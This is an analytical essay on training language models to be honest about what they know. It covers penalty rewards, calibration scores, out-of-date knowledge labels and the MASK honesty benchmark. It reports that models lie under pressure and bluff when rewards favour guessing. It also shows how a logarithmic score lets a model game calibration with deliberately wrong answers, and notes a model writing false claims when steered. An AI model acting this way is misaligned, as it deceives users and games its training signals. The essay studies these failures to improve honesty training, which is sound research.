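The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of p, while declining gets 0, so the model does best to answer every question, however poor its guess. Most tests of language models also favour guessing over declining, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The paper adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a reward based on their preferences can also favour bluffing.

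*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares language models to students who guess on a hard exam because blank answers earn nothing. It argues for changing how the main existing benchmarks score answers rather than adding new tests for made-up facts. That seems right as long as developers compete on those benchmarks, because they would still have a reason to train models to guess even if a separate test measured honesty.

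Suppose that a wrong answer instead costs λ:

- a correct answer earns 1
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −λ

Answering now earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than declining when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is the stakes rule for setting a threshold, with the value of a correct answer fixed at 1. A developer who wants a break-even point of τ can set λ to τ / (1 − τ). The table applies this to the model that gives the right year for Elizabeth's death seven times in ten.

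| Penalty for a wrong answer, λ | Break-even confidence | Average reward for answering at p = 0.7 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.20 | decline |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.00 | decline |

Rewarding the model for declining has a similar effect. If "I don't know" scores r points, the break-even point becomes (λ + r) / (1 + λ). With no penalty for errors and half a point for declining, it is 0.5, the same as with a penalty of 1 and no points for declining.

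*TruthRL* (2025) uses the version with a penalty of 1. Its training method, GRPO, draws a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group of ten contains seven correct answers, two wrong ones and one refusal, the average reward is 0.5. The refusal scores 0, which is below average, so it becomes less probable. If the group contains nine wrong answers and one refusal, the average is −0.9, and the refusal becomes more probable. Each group thus gives a small new measurement of the current model's sampled accuracy.

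With a two-valued reward, which treats refusals and wrong answers alike, the model in *TruthRL* soon declined almost no questions. With the penalty for wrong answers, it kept declining some questions, but over time it declined less often on questions where at least one response in the group was correct. A break-even point of 0.5 is still quite low, since a model that follows it perfectly will answer questions it gets wrong 49 percent of the time. A medical service would presumably want a larger penalty.

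The break-even formula also assumes that the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. If it can't distinguish a question with p = 0.9 from one with p = 0.3, it can only base its decision on their average p. Raising the penalty would then make it decline both questions, including the one it would usually get right.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A reward with a fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model. Damani and colleagues at MIT avoid this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by having the model state its confidence, q, alongside its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods for building AI agents, gives their reward as

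reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If an answer is right 70 percent of the time, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. The first term grows with p, so the model also earns more by giving the answer most likely to be right.

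The logarithmic score, a common alternative that also encourages accurate confidence, would not work here. It adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A model that has an even chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.5 would receive −0.19 on average. It could receive 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. A deliberately wrong answer therefore gets a higher average reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65 percent.

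Damani and colleagues found this problem in a toy prediction task. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which made it almost perfectly calibrated but left its accuracy at zero. With the Brier score, it reached 34 percent accuracy with a calibration error of only 0.02. Good calibration therefore isn't enough, and anyone who reports it should report accuracy too.

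A stated confidence lets users apply their own threshold to each answer, but they have to read the number and act on it. Many would find a plain "I don't know" easier to use.

### Labels that go out of date

A label describes the model that produced the sampled answers, but fine-tuning changes that model. Yang, Chern and colleagues call the model M_t before a round of training and M_{t+1} after it, so the labels come from M_t but users talk to M_{t+1}.

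Training can make a "known" label false by causing the model to lose the fact. In the SliCK experiments, full training on Unknown examples left the model with only 56 percent accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. Ordinary training has a milder version of this effect. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions and responses from the Alpaca dataset, aiming only to teach it to follow instructions. Its accuracy on facts held out for testing ended 7.4 percentage points below its peak.

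Training can also make an "unknown" label false. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned roughly 95 percent of the unknown facts in its training data. Training on MaybeKnown examples also improves recall of other facts of the same kind. Some of these would fail a strict threshold before training and pass it afterwards.

Labels near the threshold are probably the first to go out of date. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a model forgets a fact when a wrong answer's score overtakes the right answer's, which takes less interference if the two scores were already close. A model that answered 1603 seven times in ten is therefore more likely to change its answer than one that gave it every time.

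Repeating the labelling after each round would fix this in principle, but it takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to label their questions once. Relabelling could also reinforce mistaken refusals if graders count refusals as wrong answers. Suppose the first round of training makes a model decline a question it used to get right. The new label would be "unknown", and the next round would train the model to decline the question again. To avoid this, researchers could tell the model to answer every question while they collect labels, or leave refusals out of the count.

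Labels from a different model are an extreme case of labels that don't match what the model knows. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama 2 model with labels made from the answers of Mistral and Baichuan 2. Its truthfulness score was 69 percent with Mistral's labels and 62 percent with Baichuan's, compared with 75 percent with its own. With Baichuan's labels, it declined to answer about four fifths of the questions it knew the answers to. Both sets also contained more "unknown" labels than Llama's own, which could account for some of the extra refusals. Labels from a slightly earlier version of the same model should do much less harm.

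Developers can also limit how much the model changes. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned almost none of the unknown facts in its training data. It kept 93 percent accuracy on the known facts set aside for testing, compared with 78 percent when they updated the whole model. Ni and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small add-on to predict confidence. If the developer switches off the add-on while the model answers, the answers come from exactly the model that the researchers sampled.

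Reinforcement learning keeps scoring new responses, so its labels don't go out of date during training. But it can change the model's accuracy as well as its willingness to answer, so a list of known and unknown questions made before training needs to be checked again afterward.

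## What each criterion asks honesty training to reward

The training methods described so far base rewards on whether a model's answers are correct. They don't check how the model came to be correct, which is what reliability, safety and sensitivity are about.

If developers used one of these criteria to label training examples, they would train the model to answer when it meets the criterion for knowing a fact and to abstain when it doesn't. If the criterion comes in degrees, they would train the model to hedge on facts with middling scores by giving its answer with a warning that it may be wrong.

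### Six invented cases

- **Robust recall**: The model learned from many good sources that Elizabeth I died in 1603. It gives that year 99 times in 100 under every common wording.
- **Stable shortcut**: The model has no information about where Astrid Lindgren was born, but it always answers "Sweden" because of her name. Guessing from names gives the right country for 80 percent of people.
- **Lucky guess**: The model gives ten different dates for an obscure chemist's birthday, and one of them is right.
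- **One good wording**: The model names the capital of Germany correctly ten times out of ten under one wording and twice out of ten under another.
- **Stable error**: A village church dates from 1841, but the only page about it in the training text says 1814. The model answers 1814 every time, under every wording.
- **Silent recognition**: The model never names a singer's record label in a thousand tries, but a probe of its hidden states ranks the right label above every wrong one.

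In the table, the threshold is seven correct answers out of ten. Reliability means the success rate across similar questions, and safety means basis safety. Internal ranking rewards the right answer if a probe ranks it first. An asterisk marks a verdict that would change under another reasonable reading of the criterion.

| Case | Bare threshold | Reliabilism | Safety | Sensitivity | Internal ranking |
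|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust recall | answer | answer | answer* | answer | answer |
| Stable shortcut | answer | hedge* | abstain* | abstain | answer |
| Lucky guess | abstain* | abstain | abstain* | abstain | abstain |
| One good wording | answer* | hedge* | abstain* | answer* | answer* |
| Stable error | abstain | abstain* | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| Silent recognition | abstain | abstain* | abstain | abstain* | answer |

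Robust recall passes every test, unless safety requires no errors in close cases. It would then fail the safety test, because one draw in a hundred gives a wrong year.

The criteria give different results for Lindgren because they test different things. The threshold and the ranking depend only on whether "Sweden" comes out on top. Under reliabilism, the process is 80 percent reliable if it is defined as guessing from names, but 100 percent reliable if it is defined as answering this one question. Safety depends on whether a question about someone else with a Swedish name counts as a nearby case. The answer fails sensitivity because Lindgren could have had the same name if she had been born in Norway. Hedging seems the best policy here, since a name is evidence of where someone was born, but not strong enough to justify a flat answer.

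In every column, the model abstains on the chemist's birthday. But the one-of-ten rule would reward the guess. Belief safety would also reward it, because the birthday could not easily have been a different date.

For the capital of Germany, the threshold verdict depends on which wording the researchers used. Under reliabilism, the pooled score of 12 correct answers out of 20 favors hedging, although each wording alone would give a clear verdict. Safety fails because a user could easily have chosen the bad wording, unless that wording is so rare that a tolerant version of safety can ignore it. Sensitivity holds, at least under the good wording, because if the capital were still Bonn, the training text would reflect that and the model would probably answer "Bonn". Nozick's full theory also requires adherence, which fails under the bad wording. A probe may rank "Berlin" first under one wording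 and not the other, so the last verdict needs checking too.

When a model knows a fact but answers wrongly under one wording, developers would do better to train it to give the right answer under that wording than to abstain. In the SliCK experiments, facts that a model recalled under only some prompts made the most useful training examples.

In the record label example, the model's own answers are all wrong, so the threshold and safety criteria do not count it as knowing the label. Reliabilism would if the process being judged were choosing from a list rather than producing an answer, and sensitivity might if a readable hidden state counted as a belief. Only the ranking criterion clearly favours rewarding an answer. But training the model to name the label would change what it can say, which is a different aim from making it honest about what it can say now.

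### What the labels would cost

| Criterion | Data it needs | Main cost | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare threshold | repeated answers to one wording, and an answer key | sampling and grading | rewarded guessing |
| Reliabilism | the same, for a whole group of similar questions | deciding which questions are similar | rewarded guessing where the group's average is good |
| Safety | answers under several wordings and contexts, ideally from several training runs | checking paraphrases, and retraining | excessive refusal |
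| Sensitivity | answers from models trained on altered text | retraining | labels that nobody can compute |
| Internal ranking | access to hidden states, graded candidate answers and a trained probe | many samples per question | rewarding answers that merely sound familiar |

Even the least demanding labels take a lot of computation. Ni and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 567,647 training questions, or about 11.4 million answers for each model. Reliabilist labels take little extra computation, because they can use the same answers once someone has sorted the questions into groups.

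Testing several wordings doesn't have to take many more answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* used 32 answers without reasoning for each fact. A developer who plans to draw 20 answers could draw two under each of ten wordings instead of 20 under one. Two answers are too few to reveal much about any single wording, but the average over ten wordings is a better guide to what users will experience. The extra work is writing the paraphrases and checking that they mean the same thing.

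Some parts of safety, and all of sensitivity, can only be tested with other training runs, which are far more expensive. One run can test many facts at once, as the Persian experiment did with 500, but retraining a frontier model to label some trivia questions isn't feasible. Sensitivity is therefore more useful for auditing a few facts, or for finding kinds of question where shortcuts are likely, than for labelling a training set.

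### The model that is sure and wrong

The church is a harder case than it looks in the table, where every column lists "abstain". The model doesn't know when the church was built, because knowledge requires truth and the church does not date from 1814. But by most of the tests that could show belief in a language model, it does have a belief about the church. It gives the same date under every wording, and would presumably say that the church was already standing at the Battle of Waterloo in 1815.

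When a model consistently believes a wrong answer, labeling by correctness trains it to refuse. Under the scoring that Yang, Chern and colleagues use to define honesty, a model earns 1 on an "unknown" question for saying that it doesn't know and 0 for anything else, including the answer it believes. This rewards the model for denying that it has an answer. Meta's procedure for Llama 3 also replaced consistent errors with refusals, so it can have the same effect.

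In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give definitions that separate the two aims. For every statement S:

- a **truthful** system states S only if S is true
- an **undeluded** system believes S only if S is true
- an **honest** system states S only if it believes S

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. The model that answers 1814 is honest about the church but deluded, so its answer is not truthful.

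The refusal, by contrast, can be true but dishonest. "I don't know when the church was built" is true because a false belief isn't knowledge. But if the model still believes the date is 1814, and would act on that belief elsewhere, it is asserting something it doesn't believe. Evans and colleagues say a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, but this refusal is an exception.

Training could also make the refusal honest by changing what the model believes. Suppose the wrong dates in the training set mostly concern small buildings, each described on only one web page. The model might learn to doubt all dates for such buildings, including some that are right. That doubt would be reasonable, and "I'm not sure" would express it accurately.

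Training can't teach a model to recognise its errors if nothing inside the model distinguishes them from its correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with perfect consistency, 950 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and has no such internal difference between the two groups. A predictor trained on squared error does best by giving every answer a confidence of 0.95. This tells users accurately how often the model is wrong, but the model still states its 50 false beliefs. Fine-tuning on refusals instead pushes the model to memorise the 50 questions, which doesn't help it recognise other errors and may make it refuse other questions that look similar.

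Correcting the date would be better than either option, and the labelling process has an answer key that shows the date is wrong. But Gekhman's and Kaplan's teams found that training a model on many unfamiliar facts can displace facts it learned earlier.

Evans and colleagues prefer to set standards for truthfulness, partly because people can check a statement against the world without finding out what a system believes. They also worry about "strategic delusion". If developers reward a system for saying something false but penalise it for dishonesty, it can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Correctness labels avoid this problem because they don't reward false statements, even when the system believes them.

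But their standard is more lenient than a correctness label. They would penalise a *negligent* falsehood, one that was unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Repeating 1814 would not be negligent if the only page about the church gave that date and looked reliable, but it probably would be if five better sources in the training text said 1841.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

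Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* to measure whether models say what they believe. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a factual question, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, with a prompt that pressures the model to misstate the answer. The prompt might ask for a press statement that would read better with a false figure.

The researchers ask the model about the same claim three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat the shared answer as the model's belief, B. Otherwise they record no belief. They count the model's statement under pressure, S, as a lie if it differs from B. Accuracy depends instead on whether B is true. Human labels for 150 examples agreed with the automated verdict 86.4 percent of the time.

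On this scheme, a model that always says 1814 is honest and inaccurate, because honesty requires consistency, not a match with an answer key. But MASK could miss a denial that training produced, because the model might also say "I don't know" to the neutral questions and appear to have no belief. An indirect question would be a better test. If the model says it doesn't know the date of the church but still says that the church was standing at the time of Waterloo, it has kept the old belief.

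Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Grok 2 lied on 63 percent of examples, GPT-4o on 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6 percent. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its statement had been true, its replies matched their labels in 83.6 percent of the clear cases, which is fairly good evidence that the models were not simply mistaken.

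The fall in honesty with scale is harder to interpret. The main score counts a model with no consistent belief as not lying, so a model that answered at random would score as very honest. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers can be counted as lies. Ren and colleagues also calculate lying rates without the no-belief cases, which gives a fairer comparison.

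The old figures no longer describe the best models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4 percent for that model and 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that accuracy still rises with scale across seven newer models. In honesty, most fit the old trend or fall below it, but two are well above it.

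Honesty can also get worse from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model has a lower honesty rate on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt steers it to, the model will write that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, the model recognises that the claim is false but treats the request as low in harm. A correctness label would put this in the same category as the church example, although the model has the fact right only in the moon landing case.

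Developers can change a model's honesty without teaching it any facts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B raised its MASK score from 53.6 percent to as much as 81.2 percent. The gains were smaller on questions about statistics, which were less like the examples used to build the method.

MASK is better at ranking models than at judging single replies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared MASK's labels with those of an automated judge that read the whole conversation. The judge often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest, because the model had lied about something other than the claim being tested. Training that used MASK's labels as rewards would reward some of those lies.

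### Are wrong answers invented or believed?

Yang, Chern and colleagues distinguish a *faithful* hallucination, which matches what the model has learned but contradicts the facts, from an *unfaithful* one, which the model makes up. Their method relies on the hypothesis that wrong answers to general questions, like those in TriviaQA, are more often unfaithful than faithful. They don't extend this hypothesis to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. They also assume that models seldom lie unless something in the prompt or training leads them to. MASK is compatible with this assumption because its prompts deliberately apply pressure.

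If the hypothesis is right, wrong answers should usually vary from one try to the next. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which fits this prediction. But when GPT-4 and Falcon gave perfectly consistent birth dates in Jacomy and Borra's test, GPT-4's were sometimes wrong and Falcon's nearly always were.

Ni and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, on TriviaQA itself and found that its sampled answers matched its greedy answer more often than they were correct. This is weak evidence of false beliefs, because the greedy answer is usually the model's most probable one, so some excess agreement is almost inevitable. If a wrong greedy answer comes up in six of 20 samples and the right answer in two, agreement exceeds accuracy, but nobody would say the model firmly believes the wrong answer.

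Questions that combine several facts are more troubling, because many of the model's errors on them were about as stable as its correct answers. Stability doesn't prove that a model believes its answer, since it can repeat a guess based on someone's name.

The hypothesis was reasonable for a Llama 2 model answering trivia in 2023, but it is riskier now. Frontier models have stored nearly all well-documented facts, so fewer of their errors can come from missing knowledge. Some will be false beliefs, some will be failures to recall a stored fact, and a few will be mistakes in the answer key. To check, researchers could ask a model MASK's neutral and indirect questions about each of its TriviaQA errors and count how many of the wrong answers stay the same.

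### What "I don't know" reports

People who say "I don't know" usually mean that they lack the information. A model trained on sampled accuracy learns to say it when its answer would probably be wrong. Lacking the information and being likely to answer wrongly often, but not always, coincide.

Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue can correctly predict that they won't produce it in the next ten seconds and still insist that they know it. A lottery player can be nearly certain that their ticket has lost and still say that they don't know yet. The record label resembles the first case. If a model could detect that it had stored the answer, the most informative reply would be "I may know this, but I can't recall it". A developer could then let the model reason for longer or give it a list to choose from.

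Ni and colleagues have the model give its confidence before it answers, so the number is a forecast for the question rather than a judgement of a particular answer. In the Elizabeth example, a well-calibrated model would report 0.7 on all ten tries, including the three where it then gives the wrong year. A check made after the answer could do better, if the model can recognise 1601 as a mistake once it has written it.

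Yang, Chern and colleagues note that calibration is usually measured against facts about the world, so a well-calibrated model is not necessarily honest. A model could state its chance of being right with perfect accuracy and then, under pressure, assert a claim it gives a 1 percent chance of being true.

### Knowing and knowing that one knows

A forecast of one's own accuracy is a belief about oneself, and people can know a fact without having such a belief. Radford described a man who correctly answers 1603 while thinking that he is guessing. If Radford was right that the man knows the date, then he knows it without knowing that he does. Reliabilists can accept this, since a reliable process can produce his answer without his knowing how reliable it is.

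A threshold can easily produce this gap. Suppose knowing an answer requires a 0.7 chance of giving it correctly, and a model has a 0.72 chance. The model knows the answer by that rule, but a slightly different prompt could lower its chance to 0.68. If it said "I know this", the claim would be true but could easily have been false. The model can safely claim to know only if its chance of answering correctly is above the threshold by some margin.

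The two abilities can also fail separately. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. It says "I know" on 500 of those 600 and on 50 of the other 400, so it fails to recognise 100 answers it knows and falsely claims to know 50. More training text might increase the number of answers the model knows without improving its judgement about which answers to trust. Training it on refusals targets that judgement and need not add any facts.

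A label such as "known" describes the model's success on a question, but developers use it to train the model to estimate its own success. The model can learn to do this only if success correlates with something it can detect, such as a large gap between its top two answers or a familiar name. Without such a signal, the model can't generalise from the labels, even if they are all correct.

### Whether a good forecast is enough

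One could reply that a developer only needs a model that can forecast how likely its answer is to be correct, and that "knows" is just a convenient shorthand for a high forecast. Ni and colleagues come close to this position, since their training target depends only on how often the model is right, regardless of how it arrives at its answers.

This approach has several advantages. It needs no theory of belief, and anyone with an answer key can check a forecast, whereas nobody can compute sensitivity for half a million questions. A forecast also comes in degrees, so it avoids the arbitrary line between known and unknown, and users can weigh it against their own stakes.

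Developers already make useful comparisons of this kind without having to define knowledge. Anthropic's system card reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions in 41 subject areas that models answer without looking anything up. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less often, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

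The weakness of the position is that a forecast can be well calibrated on one mix of questions and badly calibrated on another. Suppose two models each name the right country of birth for 80 percent of people in some population and always state a confidence of 0.8, so their accuracy and calibration are identical. The first has learned birthplaces person by person, with some gaps and errors, while the second guesses from names. Suppose both are then asked about the grandchildren of emigrants, whose names point to the wrong country nine times in ten. If the first model learned about these people as well as it did about the others, it is still right about 80 percent of the time, but the second is right only 10 percent of the time and still states 0.8.

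A change of wording can cause the same problem. A predictor trained on labels from the good wording about Germany would learn a confidence close to 1 for that question. If it recognised the other wording as the same question, it would probably give the same confidence, although the model answers that wording correctly only one time in five.

Ni and colleagues found that forecasts carry over to some extent to new collections of questions. On the MMLU exam, the version of their predictor that first learned from agreement did better than one trained on accuracy alone. But these results concern ranking, and a change that ruins calibration can leave ranking intact.

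A deflationist can reply that the remedy is more forecasting, since adding paraphrases and questions about the grandchildren of emigrants to the training set will improve the forecasts. This is right, and a sensible developer would do it. But to choose those questions, the developer must already suspect that names and wordings matter, and good calibration on the original set would have given them no reason to suspect it.
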